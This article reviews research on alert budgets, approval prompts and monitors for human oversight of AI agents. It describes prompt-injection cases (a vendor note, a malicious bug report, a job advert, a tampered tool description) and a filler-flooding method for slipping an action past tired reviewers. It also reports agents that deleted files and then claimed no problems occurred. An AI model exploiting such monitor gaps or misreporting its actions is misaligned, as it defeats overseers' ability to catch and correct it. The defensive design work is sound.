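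Teams should not copy the figure of 144 into an AI pipeline. It describes someone whose whole job is to watch a console, with a colleague to take over at the end of the shift, whereas the example team's lead has other work. A plant operator can also see on the same screen whether the pressure has fallen, while a reviewer may need an hour to find out whether an agent's odd network request was an attack. The IChemE Safety Centre says other industries need to calibrate the targets to their own situation.

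A team can set a daily alert budget by timing its reviewer on a few dozen alerts, then dividing the reviewer's available time by the average time per alert. If the reviewer has two hours a day and an alert takes ten minutes, the budget is 12 alerts. The selective guard's 17 alerts would be too many.

The separate limit on bursts is useful too, because a daily average hides them. Seventeen alerts spread over a day are manageable, but control room operators would call 17 alerts within ten minutes a flood. This could easily happen when several agents read the same malicious bug report. Industrial operators can also shelve a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time. A permanent mute is riskier because it could remain in a pipeline after everyone who remembers why it was set has left.

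### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tries to calculate how much an AI agent's guard should escalate if each escalation makes the reviewer a little less reliable. The idea comes from earlier research, as Turan acknowledges, and the paper applies it to coding agents. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity, *s* is how much reliability falls with each review beyond *C*, and *r_min* is the lowest reliability can fall. Turan sets *s* to 0.02 and *r_min* to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

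Turan assumed this curve and did not fit it to any data on people. The assumption almost directly implies that escalating everything can be worse than escalating less. The simulation estimates how much to escalate if the assumption is right.

It uses 125 coding-agent actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A guard, made of fixed rules and a small language model, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalated those above a threshold. A dangerous action could get through because the guard allowed it or because the tired reviewer did. The best thresholds gave these results:

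| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | The same if the guard escalates everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This table does not justify setting a guard to escalate 64% of actions. Two thirds of Turan's actions are dangerous, compared with one in a thousand in the example pipeline, where escalating 64% would mean 6,400 alerts a day.

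The formula is more useful when applied to a team's own numbers. Suppose the real alerts are spread evenly through the day. Under Turan's curve, the example team would stop this many unsafe actions with each guard setting:

| Reviewer's capacity | Sensitive (109 alerts) | Selective (17 alerts) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 25 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

The sensitive setting becomes the better one at a reviewer capacity of about 60 alerts a day, so the choice between the two guards depends on a number the team probably hasn't measured. The curve also assumes that fresh reviewers catch everything, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. It also assumes that tiredness depends only on the number of reviews, but a reviewer who finds a real problem in every second alert may well stay attentive for longer than one who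 finds a problem in every twelfth.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless filler. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 filler actions give the attack a 40% chance of approval. A guard that escalates 26% keeps the chance at zero until there are about 100 filler actions, but by 250 it reaches 80%, the ceiling for both guards. Reducing false alarms therefore forces an attacker to use more filler but doesn't prevent deliberate flooding. The chance also stays at zero only if the guard escalates the malicious action, which a higher threshold makes less likely.

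Another experiment in the paper tested whether there is a correct answer about which actions to escalate. Three AI personas, all played by one language model, labelled the 125 actions and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The most relaxed persona called 87 actions safe and the most cautious called 45 safe. Because the raters weren't human, the kappa doesn't measure how much human reviewers would disagree. A team could measure this in an afternoon by having three colleagues separately label the same hundred actions.

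### Setting a threshold from the reviewer's time

Many guards give each action a score, and a threshold determines which scores produce an alert. If the limit is 12 alerts a day, the team can run last month's actions through the guard and set the threshold where it would have produced about 12 a day. Usually, someone instead picks a score that sounds risky, and the reviewer gets however many alerts result.

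*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) shows how much it matters to set a limit on false alarms before choosing a detector. Canale simulated a company network with 26 types of attack, modelled on what Google has published about its own network, and measured the share of attacks each detector found within a fixed number of false alarms. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of attacks when the limit was 4,640 false alarms a day, but 1% when it was 100. A buyer who saw only the catch rates would have chosen these rules over a method that found 49% of attacks within ten false alarms a day by adding up weak signals about the same person or machine and giving more weight to rare ones.

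A fixed budget becomes harder to keep as the system grows. When Canale made the simulated fleet ten times larger, the share of attacks found within the budget fell by half. If the example team went from 10,000 agent actions a day to 100,000, the selective guard would send 170 alerts instead of 17. The team would have to add reviewers, improve the ranking or accept that more unsafe actions go unreviewed.

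Actions that score just below the threshold don't trigger an alert, so a reviewer can miss an attack made of small steps. For example, the agent could read a settings file, install a small package and contact a new address, with each step scoring too low for an alert. A strict daily quota can also hide an attack, because 40 actions may score above the threshold that day and the lead would see only 12. It is safer to use the budget to choose the threshold and then let the number of alerts vary. If the team has to hold some alerts back, the lead should at least see how many.

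Teams also cut alerts by writing exceptions for known false alarms. A narrow exception, such as one for the dummy password file, removes a benign trigger at little risk. Broad exceptions are riskier. In Canale's simulation, tuning to known activity reduced recall by two thirds on attack types that nobody had tuned for.

### Severity levels

Severity levels sort alerts by how quickly someone must respond. The example team might use three levels: wake someone up, review the alert the same day, or leave it for the weekly summary. Sending an access token to an outside address belongs in the top level, an unfamiliar library in the middle one, and a blocked but harmless command in the lowest.

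The industrial split of 80, 15 and 5% is a useful check on such a scheme. If half the alerts are at the top level, the lead will soon treat them all as ordinary. Very large operations can keep the upper levels small. OpenAI's March 2026 account, *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, reports about 1,000 moderate-severity cases from tens of millions of sessions, or fewer than one in 10,000. People can read that many cases, though a monitor that detected very little would also report few.

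Severity is a poor guide to which alerts are real. It usually describes how bad an event would be if the alert were right, and a rule's author sets it without knowing the organisation. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, compared ways of ranking alerts on eight data sets. Their main measure was the chance that a real alert ranks above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking by severity scored 0.72 on average and was close to guessing on three of the data sets. A weighted combination that also included the number of alerts, and the number of different kinds of alert, from the same machine at about the same time scored 0.92.

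One of the data sets had 44 real alerts among 9,186. An analyst who read only the top tenth would have found 43 of them with the combined ranking and about 29 with severity alone. That is a big gain for a few lines of arithmetic, but the analyst would still read about 900 alerts to find 43 real ones. Seven of the eight data sets also come from test networks with simulated users, though the ranking did well on the one with real company activity.

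The best version of this ranking uses alerts from before and after each event, so each score is delayed by half an hour. When it used only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, hardly better than ranking by severity. Half an hour is too long to leave a leaked token unreviewed, so alerts at the top severity level should skip the ranking and go straight to a person, while the rest can wait to be ranked.

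### Grouping alerts and removing duplicates

Grouping combines related alerts into one. If the example agent tries 40 times to reach the same blocked address, the lead needs one alert with the count. In a test for *CT0* (2026), a project on AI models for cybersecurity, grouping by machine, rule and five-minute period reduced 1.59 million alerts to 47,064. Real attacks also tend to set off many alerts. When an intruder took over a server at the supercomputing facility in November 2021, the server set off 1,069 alerts for web login attempts, along with a few dozen of other kinds.

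Those few dozen covered password guessing and scans of other machines, and the staff learned more about the intrusion from them than from the thousandth login attempt. A group that displays only its most common alert would hide them. Grouping can also hide a single success among many failures. If the example agent's 41st attempt reaches the address, that attempt matters most, but it may be added to a grouped alert that the lead has already closed. A group should therefore produce a new alert when an attempt succeeds, when a new kind of action or a new target appears, or when the severity rises.

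Grouping alerts by agent puts everything one hijacked agent did in a single place, but it also splits an attack on ten agents into ten small groups, any of which might look like a minor glitch. For prompt injection, grouping by the source the agents had read often makes more sense, since one malicious bug report can affect all of them.

Removing duplicates goes further than grouping because it discards repeats of an alert that someone has already seen. This is safe only if the repeats are the same event, which identical text doesn't guarantee. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) checked 225 attack alerts and found three log lines that matched harmless activity in everything except the time and the process number. A filter that had learned to drop the harmless lines would have dropped those too. In the example pipeline, a filter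 that compares only the command's name would treat uploads to two different addresses as duplicates. The filter should compare the full command, its target and the account that ran it. It should also count the repeats and let the alert return after a set time, as a shelved alarm does.

### Letting a model discard alerts

A team can also put a second AI model between the guard and the reviewer to investigate each alert and close those that look harmless. Results so far vary widely. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent kept 461 of 475 real cases (97.1%) and dismissed 73.4% of the false ones. At those rates, the reviewer would see about 35 of the sensitive guard's 109 alerts, including nearly all of the nine real ones.

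The tradeoff was much worse in Canale, where a language model working alone removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also closed the alerts for 31 to 44% of the attacks. At those rates, 15 or 16 of the same 109 alerts would remain, including five or six real ones. If the lead then caught 90% of the real ones, the team would stop between 4.5 and 5.6 unsafe actions a day. The low end is no better than having the lead review all 109 alerts at a 50% catch rate.

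Tsegai and colleagues studied how such mistakes happen by giving 1,247 alerts to five common designs of AI agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Even the best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents often searched the logs, found nothing and took this as evidence that the alert was harmless, although they may have run the wrong search. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches came back empty and 30.3% when they didn't. Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one design, self-review corrected 16 decisions and changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

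The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third decides, with stronger evidence required to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. But the test was easier than it sounds, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. With hindsight, a filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence to close an alert is still sensible, because analysts may never look at a closed alert again.

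Simple methods are worth trying before a model. The *CT0* test also used a model to pick the quarter of the 47,064 groups most worth reading. It kept 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, while picking at random would have kept about 25% and ranking by the number of alerts in each group kept 42.4%. The model was given little more than the name of the rule and a rough count, so more detailed information might have helped. *CT0*, Tsegai and colleagues and part of the comparison by Uetz and colleagues all rely on data from the same family of test networks. Attacks in those networks set off many alerts, which favours ranking by count. A careful intruder who acts once would rank near the bottom.

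Canale's most successful arrangement limits what the model may decide. Fixed rules send the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close other alerts only when it is very confident. In three simulated runs, this pipeline found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new runs, the pipeline found 57%, and the model closed four attacks. On types of attack held back from the tuning, the pipeline found just 17%. Most of that loss probably comes from the earlier stages, since the model can't review an attack that never produced an alert.

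Someone should read a random sample of the discarded alerts, no matter what discarded them. If a model as error-prone as Canale's closed about 93 of the example's alerts a day, three or four of them would be real, and a lead who reread ten a day would find a real one about every three days. A better model is harder to check. After a month of rereading ten a day and finding nothing, the lead could be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of the closed alerts were real, but that could still mean almost one unsafe action a day.

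## Choosing what an alert or approval prompt says

Once a team has cut its alerts to a number the reviewer can handle, each one still has to contain enough for a decision. Many approval prompts show little more than the next command. A reviewer usually needs six things:

- the limit at stake, in the words of the person who set it
- the exact action, including the file, the recipient and the account
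- the source, meaning the task the agent was doing and any outside material it had read
- the consequence, meaning what would change if the action ran
- what is still uncertain
- the available responses, and what each would do

The software that pauses the agent already has the exact action and often the limit. The source and the consequence are harder to determine because they depend on earlier steps.

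### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an approval prompt misleads the reviewer by showing only the next action. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection, then copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The agent may send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A careful reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, and the auditor receives the data the user wanted to hold back.

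This is a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the proposed action with earlier steps. A local violation, such as an email to a forbidden address, is visible in the action itself. Displaying the recipient more prominently would help a reviewer catch the forbidden address but not the problem with the invoices. A cumulative violation could also happen in the example pipeline, where the agent often attaches logs to public bug reports, because a test script may have copied an access token into one of those logs.

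A full history of the agent's steps would contain the missing evidence, but the reviewer would have to find the few steps that matter. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that connects those steps for the reviewer. It shows:

1. the user's original restriction, word for word
2. the exact tool, file and recipient
3. one statement of the combined effect, which in the invoice case is that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor
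4. links to the recorded steps that support the statement

The facts on the approval screen come from a trusted recorder, a component outside the agent's control that logs what the agent did. The screen doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the request's effect with the restriction. An approval covers only the inputs shown, and the software checks again if the agent changes the file or the recipient afterwards.

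### The Cumulative Consent Ledger study

Hossain and colleagues compared the ledger with three simpler interfaces. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. Each request involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and came at the end of a workflow of up to 12 steps.

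| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional prompt: a short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action: adds the tool's full inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log: adds the user's restriction and every step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
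| Ledger: the same facts as the full log, reorganised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means more demanding work.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 of 120 with the conventional prompt to 39 with the full log, and then to 29 with the ledger. The added information accounts for about three quarters of the total drop (27 of 37).

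The benefit of reorganising the facts is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, which includes no effect. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, with an interval from almost zero to 11 seconds. A team that can't build a ledger could still get much of the benefit by adding the restriction and the relevant history to its prompts.

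Legitimate approvals fell from 110 of 120 with the conventional prompt to 103 with the ledger. Unsafe approvals fell by much more, 37, so the ledger didn't reduce them mainly by making people refuse everything.

The example team can use these rates for a rough estimate. Its selective guard sends 17 alerts a day, of which 7 are real. If the guard paused each action for approval and the lead performed like the participants, the lead would stop 3.2 of the 7 with a conventional prompt, 4.7 with a full log and 5.3 with a ledger. Mistaken refusals would rise from about 0.8 to 1.4 a day. The ledger would take about 17 seconds longer per request than the conventional prompt, or five minutes a day, which is worthwhile if the rates hold.

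The ledger study's results may not hold in daily work. Even with the conventional prompt, participants refused 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. Participants had no other work to do, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Each participant saw only 12 requests, so the study can't show whether people would keep reading the ledger after several hundred. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

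The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on several linked steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 with each interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data moved through three or four files. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases but haven't tested either.

### Reporting missing evidence

The participants saw correct statements of the consequences. In a real pipeline, a monitor has to work these out, and a reviewer never sees a violation that it misses. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues tracks the ancestry of each file. If the agent reads files *z₁* to *zₖ* and then writes a new file *z′*, the monitor records

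ancestry(*z′*) ⊇ ancestry(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(*zₖ*).

The new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive. This rule is deliberately cautious, but knowing the sources isn't enough to decide the invoice case. A file of summary totals also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor also has to check how the agent derived the file.

The monitor then returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when its record is too incomplete to trace the action. With only two verdicts, it would have to treat missing evidence as safe or as a violation, and the reviewer couldn't distinguish a clean result from a check that never happened. In the tests, the software blocked unknown cases along with violations. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person instead and stating what evidence is missing. This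 makes sense when the person can fill the gap, for example by opening the file.

The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violating test cases (89.2%), allowed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. On 120 harmless cases, it raised 5 false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Without the file ancestry, it caught 48 of the cumulative violations. Without the comparison with the user's own restriction, it caught 30 of them, and its false alerts tripled. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for checking what this user prohibited.

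The researchers also let the monitor block actions during 120 attacks on each of two small open models. Successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

These results depend on a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of it, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case meant that only 76.7% of harmless tasks were completed. A team whose recorder covers only some of its tools should expect similar results. Checking every action would also raise too many false alerts. At a rate of five in 120, or about 4%, the example pipeline's 9,990 safe actions would produce around 400 false alerts a day. Running the monitor only before actions with outside effects, such as uploads and changes to permissions, is better. The test cases came from just 24 attack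 scenarios and their harmless counterparts, so the true rates could be quite different.

### Showing the effect of a command

A reviewer can learn very little from even a complete and exact command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports described AI agents damaging or leaking files, or flaws that could let them do so. In 31 of the reports, one cause was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

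Long commands are also hard to judge. In one test, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it for the result. The commands changed "hello" to "replaced" on one line, an edit anyone could have checked at a glance. The prompt also offered to stop asking about that editing command, although the same command could ruin another file.

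Users rarely file a public report when a prompt works, so the figure of 31 in 290 doesn't measure how often prompts mislead people. An AI agent assigned many of the labels, which the researchers then reviewed. But the reports show why the agent shouldn't write the description of an action's effect. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately afterward said that no problems had occurred.

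Observing a command's effect directly is safer than predicting it from the command's text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command meant to clear old build files and then rebuild a project. The command deletes only the old build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, depending on a separate file that it reads. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen. The paper describes Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container with no network access and can undo the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area, so the user can review them before they become permanent.

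Caper passes a short report of the observed effects to a model, which approves or blocks the command. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks with hidden harm and on 102 safe twins, which had the same request and command but a harmless tool:

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
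| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects prevented harm about as well as observed ones, but with predictions the model still treated the safe commands as suspicious. An approval prompt should therefore show observed effects where possible and label predictions as predictions. A trial run in a container can miss harm, because a program may behave differently the next time or detect the container and hide its harmful behavior. The container also can't undo an email sent during the trial.

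The reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record of system activity. One showed that a deployment tool had replaced a source file's contents with the comment "removed". Another showed a database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes during what should have been a routine update. A person could understand either report in seconds, but Caper's tests measured a model's judgement, not a person's.

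The evidence on people is weaker. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve actions without a close look for four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to secrets. A preview of effects might also help by giving people something concrete to check. But careful people may simply be more likely to read diffs, and the researchers list the benefit of previews as a hypothesis for others to test.

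### Clear explanations and false confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family's visits to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common mistake, made six times, was estimating the youth price after failing to find it. Only three participants noticed. The estimate was part of a long list of steps, most of which were fine.

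The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

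The final design marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the ordinary display. Accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The study had 12 participants, and the uncertainty interval for the time saved includes zero, while the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

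The ticks were based on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. This may explain some of the false confidence, and is a good reason to take such marks from a trusted recorder. The question marks are still worth copying. In the earlier comparison, one participant preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had failed to find.

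People can also run many checks but miss the relevant one. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. An alert can help by naming the check that would confirm or rule out a problem, such as searching a log for a token.

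Alerts can also focus reviewers too narrowly on what the agent chose to do. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 22 people on websites with deceptive designs, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. In 10 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the deception more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often in 4 tasks and less often in 2. When overseeing the agent, they were often cautious and stopped it when it did something unexpected.

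However, several participants looked only at the product or page the agent selected and missed what was around it. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice. Tang and colleagues conclude that reviewers need more than a bare confirmation and should see what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which warning signs it noticed or ignored.

The agent's stated reasons can also mislead, especially if the agent has been hijacked. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, but a human reviewer may need them to understand the task. The alert should label them as the agent's claims and separate them from the recorded facts.

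### Rewriting an alert

Suppose the example agent tries to attach a log to a public bug report at 3:12 in the morning. The guard blocks the upload and sends the team lead this alert:

> HIGH RISK: possible data exfiltration
>
> Agent 3 attempted: bash scripts/share-log.sh 4127
>
> Confidence: 0.87
>
> [Approve] [Dismiss]

The lead can't tell from this whether the data has left, what the data is or what "Approve" would do. A better version is:

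> The guard blocked agent 3 from posting a log that may contain our access token
>
> Limit: "Nothing from the settings folder leaves the company." (team rule)
>
> Action: attach debug.log to bug report 4127, which anyone can read. Command: bash scripts/share-log.sh 4127
>
> Source: agent 3 was working on report 4127, from an outside user. The report asks for "a full log with settings". Agent's explanation, unchecked: "The reporter needs the log to confirm the fix."
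>
> Consequence: a test script read the settings file that holds the token, then wrote debug.log. If the token is in the log, anyone could use it to publish software in our name. [See both steps]
>
> Not known: whether the log contains the token. Search the log to find out. Agent 3 also posted a comment on this report at 3:05, and the recorder has no copy of the text.
>
> Responses:
>
> - Keep the block and let agent 3 continue
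> - Stop agent 3 and keep all agents away from report 4127
> - Cancel the token (releases stop until someone issues a new one)
> - Allow this post once, after checking the log

Nobody has tested this exact wording on reviewers, but there is a reason for each change:

- **Heading.** It names the event and makes clear that the guard has already blocked the upload. "Possible data exfiltration" could describe almost any alert about data.
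- **Limit.** The team's own rule lets the lead judge the action against what the team decided, without having to remember it.
- **Action.** The script's name doesn't reveal that it posts a file in public. The command is still there for anyone who wants to check it.
- **Source.** The request for settings suggests that the bug report is an attack, and other agents may read it too. The alert has to mark the quotation as an outsider's words, because an attacker could write text that imitates the alert itself.
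- **Consequence.** Attaching a log is normally allowed, so the lead needs the connection between the settings file and the log. The link lets them verify it. The alert doesn't show the token, since that would create another copy of the secret.
- **Not known.** The earlier comment may already have leaked the token, in which case blocking the log is not enough. The lead might reasonably cancel the token without waiting to find out.
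- **Score.** The 0.87 is gone because it would not help the lead choose a response. It looks like an 87% chance of a real attack, but a guard's score may mean nothing of the kind.
- **Responses.** Each one states what will happen, while "Dismiss" might close the alert or release the upload.

The choice of responses also reflects what users have asked for. Four of the 12 participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that tools make clear whether an action can be undone and let users refuse one action without rejecting the whole approach. In the example, keeping the block stops one upload while the agent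 goes on fixing the bug. If the lead thinks the report is malicious, they can stop all work on it so that the agent doesn't look for another way to post the log.

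## Getting an alert noticed and acted on

The rewritten alert is useful only if the team lead sees it in time, believes it and can act on it. The same alert, sent at 3:12 in the morning, could reach the lead immediately by phone or sit in an inbox until nine.

### From warning to response

Conzola and Wogalter (2001) surveyed research on workplace warnings and described the response to a warning as a series of stages. The person has to notice the warning, keep paying attention to it, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to act. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) adapted this kind of model to computer security and added two more causes of failure. The person may be unable to do what the warning asks, or an attacker or technical fault may interfere with the message.

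The alert about debug.log could fail at any of five stages:

| Stage | Possible failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The alert arrives by email while the lead is asleep | Phone whoever is on call |
| Understanding | The lead takes "blocked" to mean that the token is safe and overlooks the earlier comment | Put the earlier comment near the top |
| Believing | The last ten alerts about logs were false | Correct the rule that caused them, and link to the evidence |
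| Motivation | Cancelling the token would delay a release the lead has promised | Agree in advance that a leaked token justifies a delay |
| Ability | The lead doesn't have permission to cancel the token | Grant it, or alert someone who has it |

If the lead got through each stage 80% of the time and the failures were independent, only about 33% of alerts would get the right response. If the lead noticed every alert, this would rise to 41%, so making alerts more noticeable can't make up for problems at the later stages. Cranor cautions that people can skip or repeat stages, so the model works better as a checklist than as a way to predict behaviour.

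Cranor applies the checklist to a study of browser warnings about phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords). Some participants read the warning but misunderstood it. They thought the site had a temporary fault, so they kept clicking the link in the email. Another participant didn't take the warning seriously because the browser offered a way to continue, and said, "I figured it couldn't be that bad".

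People can also act on a warning without being able to tell whether the action worked. Cranor calls this the gulf of evaluation, a term from the designer Don Norman. Cline's staff had this problem when they deleted the wrong credential and then checked a page that didn't list the exposed one. If an alert has a button to cancel a token, the system should test the token afterwards and show whether it still works.

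### Passive notices, persistent reminders and interruptions

Cranor places security messages on a scale from passive to active. A passive notice, such as a coloured icon, is easy to ignore. A persistent reminder stays in view but lets the person carry on. The most active messages interrupt the person's work until they respond. Cranor recommends choosing between them based on how severe the hazard is, how often it occurs and how much depends on the person's response. If a system often interrupts people about minor hazards, they may start to ignore similar warnings about serious ones.

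Passive warnings have worked badly when people were busy with something else. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises a laboratory study that sent 60 people links to phishing sites. The sites fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. Cranor's account of the same study helps explain the differences. The passive warning usually appeared a few seconds after the page and vanished if the person typed anything. Some participants mistook Internet Explorer's interrupting warning for a routine error message, while Firefox's didn't look like other browser warnings.

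A passive cue can work well when checking it takes almost no effort. Doctors sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's electronic record, so some hospitals display the patient's photograph at the top of the screen. This adds no work, because the doctor is already looking at the record and can recognise a face immediately. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers about 2.6 million orders and finds significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when a photograph was present. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of a common sign of this mistake in a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways. In the example pipeline, a coloured band on the approval prompt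 could show whether a command affects the live database or a test copy.

### The "Are You Sure?" study

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the three forms on people using AI agents that an attacker had compromised. Each of the 303 paid participants did three of nine tasks, such as answering email or choosing a job candidate. In one task, hidden text in a job advertisement made the agent write "Universität" for "University" in cover letters. In another, the attacker had altered a ride-booking tool's description so that the agent added $10 to a competitor's fare.

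Some participants saw a single disclaimer at the start. Others saw a small icon and warning beside every agent reply. The rest got a dialog that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped their work until they acknowledged it. Li and colleagues then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Participants | Noticed something wrong | Technical experts | Other participants |
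|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-time disclaimer | 183 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 60 | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interruption | 60 | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Participants correctly described the attack in 2.7% of cases with the disclaimer and in 17.2% with the interruption. Only 24% of those who got the disclaimer had noticed it.

The results list groups of 183, 60 and 60, but the description of the method reports random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99. If assignment wasn't random, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. Interruptions and reminders both did much better than the disclaimer, but the evidence that interruptions beat reminders is weak. With 60 people in each group doing three tasks each, 20% and 25% are about 36 and 45 cases out of 180, a gap that chance could easily produce.

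The dialog also appeared only when something was wrong, so it both interrupted participants and showed them where to look. Even with this help, they noticed nothing in three quarters of cases. A real guard would sometimes miss suspicious output and show no dialog. The study measured what people reported noticing, so it doesn't show how many would have stopped the agent.

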